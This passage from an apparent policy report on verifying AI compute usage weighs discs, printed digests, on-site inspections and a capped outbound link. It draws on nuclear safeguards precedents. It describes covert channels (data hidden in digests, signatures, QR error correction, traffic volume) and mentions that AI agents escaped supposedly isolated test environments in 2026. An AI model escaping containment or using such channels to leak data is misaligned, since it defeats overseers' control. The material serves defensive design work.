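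An operator that sends released records to an international verifier could copy this system's most useful parts, mainly the seal, the receipt and the deadline for reporting a late delivery. If the courier loses the discs, the operator can write new ones, but someone has to notice the loss quickly.

### Reading the discs and keeping them outside

The verifier also has reason to distrust the discs, because a government that is breaking the rules might want to infect the verifier's computers. The verifier should therefore read the discs on a computer that has no network connection and does not start programs from discs automatically, and copy out only entries that fit the agreed format. NIST recommends scanning media before and after use and checking a hash when files move between organisations.

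Nobody should take a disc or drive back into the facility after an outside computer has read it. Doing so would make the export route a slow two-way connection, through which malware on the verifier's computer could reach the cluster and malware already in the cluster could receive new instructions.

NIST allows staff to reuse a device in a different environment after reformatting it. This seems too lenient for an isolated AI facility, at least for memory sticks. A memory stick contains a small processor with its own software, which reformatting does not change. In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that an attacker could rewrite this software so that the stick acted as a keyboard and typed commands into the computer. A blank DVD has no processor and costs less than a dollar, and the hypothetical cluster would need only 24 a year, so the operator has no good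 reason to reuse media. Anything that must be brought in, such as the verifier's list of challenged records, should arrive on separate new media or on paper.

US nuclear plants have dealt with the same problem. The original edition of Regulatory Guide 5.71, whose security controls are based on NIST's catalogue, tells plants to use a portable device in only one security level. The NRC told the industry in 2012 that its cybersecurity rule also covers digital test and maintenance equipment, so plants cannot leave a technician's diagnostic laptop out of their security plans. Read strictly, the guide would prohibit a technician from filling a memory stick in Level 4 and plugging it into an office computer in Level 2, even if the stick never returned. A write-once disc that never returns to Level 4 seems consistent with the purpose of the restriction, because it cannot carry anything back.

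The verifier can shred its discs once it no longer needs them, but the operator has to be more careful about destroying the original records. When a classified contract ends, the industrial security rule lets contractors keep classified material for two years, after which they must destroy it unless the contracting agency authorises them to keep it longer. A contractor would therefore need that authorisation if the verifier might challenge older records. Without it, the contractor could lawfully destroy the evidence.

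### Malware carried in and secrets carried out

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, according to a 2010 *Foreign Affairs* article by William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary. Malware from a foreign intelligence agency spread through classified and unclassified systems, ready to send data to servers under foreign control. The Pentagon banned flash drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010. Kaspersky, a security company, later reported that the worm, known as Agent.btz, stored information about each infected computer on any flash drive plugged into it. A drive that travelled back and forth could therefore infect a network with no route to the internet and carry the stored information out.

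Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It could spread on memory sticks, and one version used a Windows flaw to run as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the control system showed normal readings. Malware with similar abilities in an AI cluster could falsify usage records before anyone hashed them.

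In both cases the danger came from media, or perhaps a contractor's laptop, that someone brought in from outside. Exporting usage records on new discs that never return would not have made either attack easier.

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had authorised access to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. She copied hundreds of thousands of documents, some of them onto rewritable CDs that she had brought in as music, and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. She used no malware, and antivirus scans, one-way links and fresh media would not have stopped her, because she needed only a working disc drive and nobody watching.

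The military responded by restricting removable-media drives. US Cyber Command's order 10-133 is still in use. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of an inspection checklist from June, requires military sites to disable these drives on devices connected to SIPRNet. A local official may approve exceptions, but staff must then follow Cyber Command's procedures.

Exporting usage records would need one such exception. An operator could allow a single computer to write discs and disable the drives everywhere else, which would give an insider fewer opportunities to copy files than Manning had. But the two-person rule fails if both people take part in the theft, or if the second person stops paying attention, which seems quite likely after dozens of identical discs.

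### Printing the statement instead

Printing a digest avoids most of this work. DCSA's manual says that "printing eliminates the vulnerabilities associated with electronic media". If staff print selected data and someone who knows the programme reviews the page, the manual does not count this as an assured file transfer, so the rules on formats and fresh discs do not apply. The review and the classification marking are still required.

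The hypothetical cluster's daily statement is 112 bytes long. In hexadecimal, with two characters (0–9 and A–F) per byte, it comes to 224 characters, or seven lines of 32. The first line holds the date and counter, the next two hold the root digest, and the last four hold the digital signature.

Someone outside can type this in, but even a careful typist makes mistakes. A typist who gets one character in a thousand wrong has an 80% chance of copying the whole statement correctly. At one in a hundred, the chance is 11%. The signature check would detect an error but not locate it. Adding two check characters to each line, calculated from the other 32, would usually show the typist which line to retype.

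A square barcode such as a QR code would make typing unnecessary. The statement fits in a 45-by-45 grid of squares, which is about 2.3 cm wide if each square measures half a millimetre.

The daily routine could work as follows.

1. The log server builds the Merkle tree, signs the statement and prints it on a black-and-white printer inside the facility.
2. A second computer recomputes the statement from the stored records and displays the result.
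3. A reviewer compares the two character by character, checks the date and counter against the previous day's sheet, and confirms that the page contains nothing else.
4. The reviewer and a witness sign the sheet in ink, log it and file a copy.
5. A member of staff carries the sheet to an ordinary office, types or scans it into a computer and sends the statement to the verifier.
6. The verifier's software accepts exactly 112 bytes, checks the signature and confirms that the counter has gone up by one.

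The printer has to stay inside the facility because its memory may retain classified data. A colour printer would be a poor choice because many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the serial number and the time of printing, and few reviewers would notice it. If someone types the characters into another computer, the new copy won't include such marks or anything hidden in the spacing or shape of the letters.

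### What the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can read every character on the sheet, but the digest looks like any other random string, so it is as difficult for the reviewer to assess as it is for a filter in a cross-domain solution. An entry in the classification guide can settle the digest's legal status despite DCSA's rule on unintelligible text, and the second computer can verify that the digest came from the stored records.

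The second computer should have as little in common with the log server as possible. If both run the same supplier's software, one infected update could corrupt both, and their results would still agree. A data diode or a write-once disc is safer than a network cable for moving records between them inside the building, because malware on one machine could use the cable to coordinate with the other.

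Malware on the log server could hide a short message in a correct root by trying different salts until the root's first characters encoded the message. Setting the first eight characters takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which an AI chip could probably finish within minutes. At four bytes a day, the malware could leak a 32-byte encryption key in eight days. The operator can block this by having the second computer choose the salts after the log server has handed over the day's records. Both machines then compute the root from the same records and salts.

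Malware can also hide data in the signature. Many signature schemes mix a random number into each signature, and malware that picks the number can encode data in it while the signature remains valid. A scheme such as Ed25519 instead derives the number from the private key and the message. If both computers hold the key and follow the standard procedure, they produce the same signature, so the reviewer can compare the last four lines as well. The operator then has to protect two copies of the key, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

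A QR code can hide data in its errors. Scanners correct wrong squares without alerting the user, and a 45-by-45 code with medium error correction can still work with up to 36 of its 196 bytes wrong. An accomplice who knew the correct statement could recover a message from the differences. A reviewer can't check 2,025 squares by eye, so the second computer should print the code from the approved text. The operator could instead leave the code out, since typing seven lines takes only a few minutes.

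### Where people already rely on printed results and digests

Elections already use paper records this way. When the polls close, many American ballot scanners print the totals on a paper tape, which poll workers sign. Officials can later compare the tapes with the central count to check whether the electronic results changed on their way to the central office. Because a tape shows ordinary numbers, it is more like the cluster's quarterly training total than its digest.

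Machine-readable codes are contentious in voting. Some machines print a ballot with the voter's choices both in words and as a barcode, and the scanner counts the barcode. Critics object that voters cannot check the barcode. The operator and the verifier should therefore agree that the printed characters take precedence if they differ from the code.

The company Surety timestamps documents for its customers by hashing them together, and in 1995 it began publishing the combined digest each week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. Anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

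The closest precedent for an isolated computer comes from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. About four times a year, its staff and outside witnesses gather in a secure room, where an offline computer signs the keys that protect the top level of the domain name system. Before the signing, a participant reads out the digest of the incoming request as a list of words, and the others check that it matches. The files travel on memory sticks. ICANN wants as many people as possible to see what happens, whereas a classified operator wants as few as possible. The ceremony therefore shows that people can compare digests reliably, but not that a government would release one.

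### A month of records on disc or on one page

An operator that sends only one page a month can list all 30 roots with their dates and counters and sign the whole list once. The list and signature total 1,504 bytes, or 3,008 hexadecimal characters, which fit on one sheet.

| | Full records | Monthly list of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 8.64 GB | 1,504 bytes |
| What leaves the building | Two DVDs | One sheet of paper |
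| What someone must review | 43.2 million records | 30 roots, dates and counters, and one signature |
| How they can review it | Software, with a person for exceptions | A person, with a second computer |
| What the verifier can do with it alone | Add up hours by chip and by day | Confirm that no day is missing |

The page looks like the better routine export for a classified site. The operator could add the quarterly training total in ordinary digits, which a reviewer can read and the verifier can use immediately. Discs make more sense at an unclassified site whose operator is willing to release the records, or when a dispute requires a few thousand records.

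A monthly page gives the operator too much time to alter records, because the roots bind the operator only once the verifier has them. An operator that printed a root on the 1st and sent it on the 30th would have four weeks to rewrite the records and print a new one. A daily sheet shortens this to a day. If daily deliveries are too much trouble, a clerk could phone the verifier every morning and read out the previous day's root as 32 words, as ICANN's participants do, and send the signed page at the end of the month.

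## How does an escorted inspector collect records on site?

A page of digests commits the operator to its records, but someone still has to open and check them. In an escorted download, an inspector does this inside the facility.

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's annual report for 2024, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 1,388 facilities and other locations were under safeguards. Inspectors cannot stay at all of these places, so they leave equipment behind to record what happens between visits.

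### Cameras, seals and radiation monitors

An inspector who counts the spent fuel at a reactor in January and again in April could get matching counts even if someone removed fuel in February and put a dummy in its place. To rule this out, the IAEA needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets a verifier conclude nothing changed between visits.

Cameras provide part of that record. Fournier (2016) explains in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* that they take still pictures every second to every ten minutes or more, because stills save battery power and are easier to review than film. In a store where moving the material requires a crane, a picture every few minutes is enough to show the crane. Software picks out the images that contain movement, and inspectors compare them with the operator's account of its work.

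Seals show whether someone has opened a container, but they do not keep anyone out. The simplest is a metal cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. Inspectors replace it at each visit and take the old one to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with a record made before they issued the seal. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which leaves a pattern of light that an inspector can photograph and check on the spot.

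Electronic seals would be the most useful at an AI cluster. They send pulses of light through a loop of fibre and record in encrypted memory the time and duration of every opening. The facility's staff may attach and detach them, and inspectors later compare the log with the operator's declared activities. A technician could therefore open a sealed rack to replace a failed chip without waiting for an inspector.

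Radiation monitors record movements and conditions that cameras cannot capture. One portable detector, mounted on a cask of spent fuel, can store data for up to eight weeks on battery power. Another monitor calculates a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. Unexpectedly high power may mean the reactor has produced plutonium. An AI cluster turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so a similar device on its cooling pipes could serve as a power meter.

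At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities and 180 unattended monitoring systems at 64 facilities or regional offices. It verified about 25,800 seals that year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

### How the IAEA protects the data

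The operator of a nuclear plant may have unsupervised access to a camera for months, so the IAEA has to assume that someone will try to tamper with it. Fournier describes a camera in a tamper-indicating container, with three layers of cryptographic protection for its data. Inside the camera, another protected unit holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys. Devices of this kind normally erase their keys if someone breaks in, and can then no longer produce valid signatures.

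The camera's digital signature lets the inspector detect altered images, while encryption mainly helps the operator by keeping thieves and competitors from seeing inside the plant.

Neither measure proves that the camera recorded a real scene, because someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens. Inspectors therefore compare evidence from separate instruments. If a radiation reading jumps, the pictures from the same minute should show what caused it.

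A verifier could install a similar device at the hypothetical cluster: a sealed recorder that would receive a copy of every usage record over an internal one-way link, build the daily Merkle tree and sign the root with the verifier's key. The recorder would be most useful at a site that exports nothing between visits, since the operator could otherwise rewrite a whole quarter's records the night before the inspector arrived. It adds much less if the operator already sends out a daily digest. Neither the recorder nor the digest shows that the records were true.

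### Collecting data on a visit or sending it to headquarters

IAEA inspectors can review the stored data during a visit. Since 1998 the agency has also run some systems that send their data to headquarters, hoping to move work from the field to the office.

Germany's support programme for the IAEA tested this approach in the late 1990s at Ahaus, a commercial dry storage facility for spent fuel. Above all, authentic data had to reach headquarters without loss. The data also had to be encrypted, and the system had to be affordable. The project examined how remote transmission performed and what effects it might have. Open problems at the time included equipment reliability, large data volumes and delays in sending images.

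Dry storage is an easy place to start because the casks seldom move and so produce little data. Volume would not be a problem for usage records either, but losses are harder to avoid at an isolated site because a strict data diode blocks acknowledgements that files have arrived. An inspector in the building can notice a missing file and ask for it immediately.

Remote transmission has grown a great deal since Ahaus. In 2022 the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. By 2024, the latest year with published stream counts, it was collecting 1,927 streams from 167 facilities, still in 32 states. The growth has therefore come from adding equipment in countries that already allowed it. Facilities with remote transmission make up only about 12% of the facilities and locations under safeguards.

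The IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification resource mobilization priorities* lists expanding remote monitoring as a priority. The agency has approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* reports that the obstacles include unreliable power and communications and some states' hesitancy to allow remote monitoring.

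### Whether remote transmission reduced inspections

The IAEA measures inspection effort in person-days. One person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for no more than eight hours in total. The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days in 2010.

Its annual figures do not show such a saving. A regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, associates each additional remote stream with about 2.5 more inspection days a year, the opposite of what the IAEA intended. It covers 1980 to 2022 and accounts for the amount of nuclear material, the number and type of facilities, changes in states' agreements, voluntary funding and the passage of time. The association was statistically significant in two versions of the model, but remote transmission dropped out of a third version that kept only the strongest factors.

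Taken literally, the estimate means that 1,790 streams added nearly 4,500 inspection days a year, which is hard to believe. The IAEA probably installs remote equipment where it has the most work, so streams and inspection days rise together. Inspectors may also have spent the time they saved on other tasks in the field. With at most 43 years of data and eight explanatory factors, many of which grew over the same period, the regression cannot isolate the effect of remote links. But it does not support the claim that they reduce total inspection days.

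A change in the inspection rules had a clearer effect. If the IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can apply a lighter set of measures called integrated safeguards. For example, it may check spent fuel at power reactors once a year instead of once a quarter. Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year, and this result held in all three versions of the model. An AI verifier may therefore save more money by inspecting operators with a good record less often than by installing a link.

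Remote transmission is easier to justify when inspectors cannot travel. The data streams helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 alone, its inspectors spent 2,136 extra calendar days in quarantine. The streams were also critical at nuclear facilities in Ukraine during the war.

### A quarterly visit to a classified cluster

Suppose a cluster is classified Secret. Its operator sends out a daily digest on paper, and inspectors visit once a quarter to check the records behind the digests.

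**Notice.** The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires between 24 hours' and a week's notice for most routine inspections, and allows some with none. A week's notice would be acceptable for checking the cluster's records, because the verifier already holds the digests and the operator can no longer rewrite the data. It would be too long for checking the hardware, because the operator could remove an unregistered rack in that time. The verifier therefore also needs the right to make a few visits at short notice.

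**Clearance.** States may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, but an inspector they accept can usually do the job. Classified clusters are harder to inspect because a government is unlikely to clear a foreign inspector. It could clear one of its own citizens to read everything, but rival governments would have little reason to trust that person's report.

The operator can avoid this choice by preparing an inspection room outside the classified area. An uncleared inspector works there with a computer that reads the records and displays only the results. Nuclear inspections have a similar arrangement called managed access. A state may cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route to protect sensitive information, provided that the inspector can still answer the question the inspection is meant to settle. A Security Council text on Iran, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation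 Studies (2026), also calls for IAEA safeguards to respect security provisions in force.

Under the IAEA's Statute, a state may have its representatives accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay or impede the work. At the cluster, a security officer would stay with the inspector, and an engineer would handle the operator's machines. The inspector would leave any phone, watch or other electronics at the gate, except for equipment both sides had agreed on.

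The operator's data transfer agent copies the quarter's records and their salts, which total 28 GB for 90 days, to a new 50 GB write-once Blu-ray disc. The inspector brings a printed list of the 90 Merkle roots that the verifier has received. In the inspection room, the checking computer rebuilds the 90 Merkle trees and compares their roots with the list.

That takes about 260 million hashes, which a modern laptop can compute in a few minutes. The computer can also add up the training hours in all 129.6 million records and compare the sum with the quarterly total the operator released. The inspector needs a random sample only for the slower work of comparing individual records with outside evidence, such as power readings or reruns of the computation.

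Before the inspector leaves, the operator may examine the inspector's bags, notes and result sheet for classified information. The operator needs a way to object to a line on the sheet without being able to change it. If it objects, both parties can seal the sheet in an envelope and leave it at the site, and the inspector reports that the operator withheld a result. The inspector should keep the sheet in sight until then, since the operator could otherwise swap it.

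The sheet that leaves the site shows the first and last counter values, whether every root matched, whether the total was right, how many records the inspector compared with other evidence, and how many of those failed. The disc and the checking computer stay on site.

At an unclassified air-gapped site, the inspector could leave with a copy of the disc, and the verifier could then study the records for as long as it liked. The operator might still prefer a visit to mailing the disc, because its staff could answer questions about odd entries in person.

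### Whose computer reads the disc?

Each party has good reason to distrust the other's equipment. The verifier's laptop could secretly copy all 28 GB to a memory chip the size of a fingernail, or transmit some of it by radio. The operator's laptop could display "all roots match" no matter what was on the disc.

In arms control, authentication gives the inspector confidence that the equipment works as described, and certification gives the host confidence that it will not reveal secrets or cause harm. One side's checks can undermine the other's confidence. For example, a host that takes a laptop apart to look for hidden memory could also tamper with it.

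The IAEA deals with a milder version of this problem. In 2024 it jointly used 411 cameras that belonged to state or regional authorities. Sharing equipment saves money, but the agency must be able to confirm that images from cameras it does not own are genuine.

The parties can agree on a simple computer, buy its parts on the open market and inspect it together. The machine should have no wireless hardware or permanent storage, and should start from a write-once disc whose digest both parties know. Its program only has to hash records, add numbers and compare the results with a list, so it could be much shorter than pydiode, which has 1,887 lines.

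The inspector can then test the machine on a practice disc with deliberate errors. A doctored machine might detect the test and work properly only until it ended, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The practice data should therefore look like real records, with errors in places the operator could not predict.

**Random selection from duplicates.** An inspector might bring ten identical computers. The parties roll dice to choose one to read the records, and the operator dismantles five of the others. The operator never handles the chosen computer and so has no chance to tamper with it.

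If the verifier has doctored one of the ten machines, there is a 10% chance that the dice select it for use and a 50% chance that the operator takes it apart. If the verifier has doctored two, the chance of using one without the operator finding the other falls to 8.9%, and the chance that the operator finds at least one rises to 78%. A verifier caught doctoring a machine would probably lose access to the site, so few would take the risk.

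These odds hold only if the operator can recognise a doctored machine by taking it apart. Hidden memory or a radio is fairly easy to find with an X-ray and a microscope. A small change inside a processor might escape notice, and if all ten machines had the same change, choosing among them at random would not help.

**Duplicate copies under both parties' seals.** The operator writes two copies of the quarter's disc. The inspector uses one, and both parties seal the other in a container that stays at the site. If they later disagree about what the inspector's disc contained, they can open the container together. The standard IAEA agreement similarly lets inspectors obtain duplicates of the samples that an operator takes for nuclear accounting. Sealed copies help with disputes over what happened after the visit, but both discs could contain the same false records.

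One option is to export only a verdict. Britain and Norway tried this in a joint project on verifying nuclear disarmament, which began in 2007. They built a detector that measured radiation and showed inspectors only a red or green light. At the cluster, a green light would mean that all 90 roots and the total were correct.

The number of possible verdicts limits how much a malicious computer can leak. If it gives a separate result for each of 90 days, it could hide up to 90 bits in the pattern of passes and failures, although every false failure would cause a dispute. A single pass-or-fail verdict per visit carries only one bit, so four visits a year would leak at most four bits. But an inspector who sees only a failing verdict learns almost nothing about what went wrong.

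For usage records, the parties could combine these measures at low cost. The inspector's laptop and the operator's computer would both check the same disc in a room that blocks radio signals, and the inspector would report a pass only if both agreed. Neither machine would leave the site afterwards. The operator could shred the laptop, which would cost the verifier perhaps $1,000 a visit. This resembles Cankaya's design with several computing clusters, but checking usage records takes only hashing and addition, which a laptop can do. Rerunning an AI workload would still require his much larger equipment.

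### How often inspectors should visit

The IAEA sets its inspection schedule partly by how quickly a state could make a weapon from the nuclear material. It aims to detect a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, but allows a year for natural uranium. Its 2025 report on safeguards says that planners try to schedule as few visits as possible and let one inspection serve several purposes.

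The hypothetical cluster could finish a banned training run in 28 hours, so no realistic schedule of visits would let inspectors stop one. Inspectors who visit quarterly might find the evidence almost three months later, by which time the operator could have copied the finished model to many other places. Visits can still deter cheating if the operator expects inspectors to uncover it, but a verifier that needs a warning within days must get it from another source.

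The table gives the staff time for different schedules. It assumes that for each visit, two inspectors spend three days at the site and two days travelling. The last row is for two inspectors who live nearby and each work 220 days a year.

| Schedule | Inspector days a year | Longest wait for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10 | 1 year |
| Quarterly | 40 | 3 months |
| Monthly | 120 | 1 month |
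| Weekly | 520 | 1 week |
| Two residents | 440 | 1 to 3 days |

Visiting a hundred sites quarterly would need 4,000 inspector days a year, equal to more than a quarter of the total of 14,777 days the IAEA spent in the field in 2024. Money would also be a constraint. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, the IAEA plans for zero nominal growth, with no increase even for inflation, despite rising demand for its services. For the operator, each visit would take up escorts' time and might interrupt work.

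Random timing can make a few visits more effective against hidden equipment. Suppose an operator needs an unregistered rack for 30 days. If it knows the dates of the four annual visits, it can install and remove the rack between them. If visits instead fall on random days, averaging four a year, the chance of at least one in any 30-day period is about 28%. The operator would have to keep cleared escorts available all year, which is reasonable for a large cluster but may be excessive for a small one.

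### A permanent representative inside the facility

If the verifier wants checks more often than about every two weeks, one resident inspector takes less staff time than repeated visits by a pair. A resident could examine the records every morning, compare seals with the maintenance log and reach a server hall within minutes if something looked wrong.

On-site collection can be combined with unattended equipment, as it is at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. Fournier reports that the IAEA designed more than 20 monitoring systems for the plant, with hundreds of radiation detectors. The systems send their data in real time over a dedicated network to an IAEA inspection centre at the plant. An AI cluster could have a similar line from a sealed recorder to an inspection room on the same site. The verifier's representative would then get new records immediately, and no cable would have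 to leave the facility.

Governments have let foreign inspectors live at military sites before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah, from 1988 to 2001. Each side could station up to 30 people. They monitored the gates and examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, without free access to the production lines. This precedent is encouraging for inspecting a classified cluster, although a forbidden computation is much harder to detect at a gate than a missile.

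A resident inspector also learns things a visitor would not. Someone who eats in the same canteen for a year will notice when the staff start working nights, which may reveal a coming operation as clearly as a jump in chip-hours. Keeping the resident's office at the edge of the site only reduces this risk. The verifier, meanwhile, worries that a resident may grow friendly with the staff and stop asking awkward questions. Partly for this reason, the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one US nuclear plant.

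Keeping inspectors on site continuously takes more people than are there at any one time. The IAEA completed 86 staff rotations in 2024 to keep safety experts at Ukraine's nuclear power plants, under wartime conditions that few AI facilities would face. Even at a peaceful site, resident inspectors take holidays and fall ill, and they need replacements whom the host government has already accepted.

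Remote transmission could reduce the need for resident inspectors where the work is continuous. Smartt expects that plants sealing spent fuel for permanent burial may need inspectors on site unless someone develops suitable remote systems. The operator of a classified cluster who refuses a standing link faces the same choice if the verifier insists on daily checks. For a single cluster of 10,000 chips, quarterly visits with a daily paper digest look like better value. A resident inspector makes more sense at a large campus, where one office could serve a dozen clusters.

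## What are the security objections to a standing outbound link?

A standing link would bring the verifier records every day without couriers or resident inspectors, but the security officer of a classified cluster would probably refuse to install one. An intruder might use it to steal secrets, and outsiders might learn from its traffic when the cluster is busy. The supplier might have tampered with the link's hardware. The verifier might later demand more data than the operator agreed to send, and other people might ask for links of their own.

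Exporting logs on disc or paper, or admitting inspectors, carries similar risks. An operator that has to comply should therefore compare the link with the method it would otherwise use, rather than with letting no information out.

### Could someone steal a model through the link?

Malware inside the cluster could disguise stolen files as usage records and send them out every night, and the operator cannot rule out malware. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

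The best reply starts with the speed of the link. Suppose the intruder wants the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make it work), which take up 1 TB. An uncapped one-gigabit-per-second link could send them in about 2.2 hours. If the link can carry only 288 MB a day, the size of the hypothetical cluster's full usage records, the theft would take about 3,472 days. At 112 bytes a day, the size of the daily statement, it would take about 8.9 billion days.

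| What the link can carry | Time to send a 1 TB model | Time to send a 32-byte encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, uncapped | 2.2 hours | Under a microsecond |
| 9,600 bit/s serial line, uncapped | 26 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 288 MB a day | 9.5 years | The first day |
| 112 bytes a day | 24 million years | The first day |
| One rounded training total a quarter (about 11 bits) | 180 billion years | 6 years |

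These times assume that malware can replace everything on the link with stolen data. The verifier would notice if the usage records turned to gibberish, so a careful thief would have to send data more slowly. If malware could hide data in only 1% of the daily 288 MB, the theft would take about 950 years instead of 9.5. Operators whose valuable models are small have less protection, because smaller models take less time to steal. A model with 13 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 GB and would fit through the link in 90 days at the full 288 MB per day.

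The cap on outbound data has to be enforced in hardware. In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments that their developers had believed were isolated, so an operator should not rely on software alone to limit what a capable program inside the cluster can send.

A slow cable alone doesn't limit outbound data enough. A line running at 9,600 bits per second all day carries 104 MB, more than 900,000 times the size of the 112-byte daily statement. A simple circuit that accepts exactly 112 bytes and then sends nothing more until the next day would be a better limit.

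How much the link matters depends on what other data leaves the facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, in a data centre serving outside customers, the answers from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could conceal about 40 megabits per second of other data, even if the verifier reruns the work to check it. An attacker could use this to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. The estimate is a worst case in which the attacker controls every answer, and according to the paper, better methods of exact rerunning should lower it. A daily statement would add a negligible amount to a channel of that size.

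An air-gapped cluster has no outside customers, so the compliance statement may be the only data that leaves it electronically. Cankaya wants a verification system that does not lower the security standard of the facility it monitors. A commercial data centre could plausibly have such a system, but any standing link would lower an air-gapped site's security at least slightly, because the site starts with no link.

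### Small secrets that fit through a slow link

A cap on volume has almost no effect on the last column of the table, because a 32-byte key is the same size as the root digest. Malware that can choose the contents of the digest field can send out a key in a day.

A thief could already have copied an encrypted backup of the operator's 1 TB model from a commercial warehouse, and would then need only the key to read it. If the key reaches the thief in a daily statement, the thief has the whole model, and the table's figure of 24 million years no longer applies.

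Some secrets take up less data than a cryptographic key. Six bytes can specify a location anywhere on Earth to within two metres, and nine bits can specify a day in the coming year. A single bit can be enough to signal whether an operation will go ahead, if the recipient is waiting for it.

The operator therefore has to ensure that nothing inside the facility can choose the contents of the statement, as well as limiting its size.

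### Checking every byte before it leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and Cankaya's working paper describe a protected output link for the hashes from their network taps. Both assume that the device computing the hashes belongs to the verifier and may be designed to steal the operator's secrets. The same design would work for the sealed recorder that a verifier might install at the hypothetical cluster to build the daily Merkle tree.

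The statement has a fixed format in which the operator can predict every field. The salts would otherwise be a free choice, so the two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol whose result neither controls.

1. The recorder sends the statement as pulses of light into its only outgoing fibre.
2. A passive splitter diverts part of the light to the operator's computer, which has already worked out the statement from its own copy of the records. It compares the two.
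3. The rest of the light goes to a forwarding unit that belongs to the operator. The unit turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits again with its own laser. Any message hidden in the colour or strength of the original light stops here.
4. The unit holds the statement until a fixed time, so the recorder cannot signal through the moment of sending.
5. A second splitter returns a copy of the new light to the recorder, which lets the verifier's device confirm that the operator's unit changed nothing.

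Each side trusts only its own computers. The parts both must trust are splitters and one-way optical components, which contain no processor. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

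With a continuous stream of hashes, a splitter may reveal a leak only after the data has left. Cankaya argues that late detection would still deter a rival government, which has a lot to lose if the operator catches it even once. The argument is weaker against malware from an unknown third party, because the operator may never find out who was responsible, and late detection can't undo the theft of a key.

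A daily statement can arrive a few minutes late without causing problems, so the operator's forwarding unit can wait for the comparison and send the statement only if every byte matches. This stricter rule would prevent the leak instead of detecting it afterward.

The signature is harder for the operator to check than the other fields. If the recorder signs with the verifier's key, the operator does not have that key and cannot compute the signature for comparison. The two sides could use a scheme such as BLS, which allows only one valid signature for each key and message, so the recorder cannot choose among several. Anyone can check that signature with the public key.

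The recorder could still leak data one bit at a time by deliberately sending wrong statements to cause gaps. An intruder who controlled the recorder, the operator's computer and the forwarding unit could defeat all five steps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calls for specialists in both cyber and physical security to test the design by attacking it.

Extra precautions can also do harm. *Information Security Implementations for Remote Monitoring* (Nilsen, 1997) describes a Sandia National Laboratories project to monitor stored nuclear material remotely. The team had no requirement that defined "secure enough", so it kept making the design more conservative and complicated, which made the system less reliable, harder to use and more expensive. Reviewers then persuaded the team to simplify it. The five steps above already involve several machines, so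 an operator should think hard before adding a sixth step.

Most of the sensor data in Nilsen's system was unclassified, so the sensors could sit outside the classified network, with a one-way link carrying their readings in to its users. At an AI cluster, a power meter outside the classified network could likewise send readings to the verifier without any cable from the chips, which would avoid part of the problem. But power readings measure computation only coarsely, and they reveal how busy the cluster is.

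Discs, paper and inspectors can leak secrets too. A monthly pair of DVDs carries the same 288 MB a day as the capped link, so stealing a 1 TB model that way would also take about 9.5 years. A printed statement has the same 32-byte weakness as an electronic one, and the same remedy. Inspectors are the worst risk for large thefts. A 1 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, so an inspector who smuggled one past the guards could take the whole model in a single visit. The link's particular weakness is that an intruder can exploit it from a distance, without needing someone to carry the data out.

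### Does the traffic show when the cluster is busy?

Encryption hides what a message contains, but a watcher can still see its size and when it leaves. Suppose the cluster's chips write usage records only while they are working. At 60% load the nightly file would be 173 MB, and at 95% it would be 274 MB. Anyone who could tap the operator's internet line would see the increase. If the cluster sent a report after every job, the watcher could also count the jobs and estimate how long each one ran.

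A foreign intelligence service could use the file sizes to predict military operations, just as it could use published chip-hours, and the operator would have no sign that anyone was watching.

For usage records, the operator can answer this objection simply by always sending the same amount of data at the same time. In the hypothetical cluster, idle chips write records too, so the nightly file never changes size. The daily statement also stays the same size, and the forwarding unit can send it at 2 a.m. every night.

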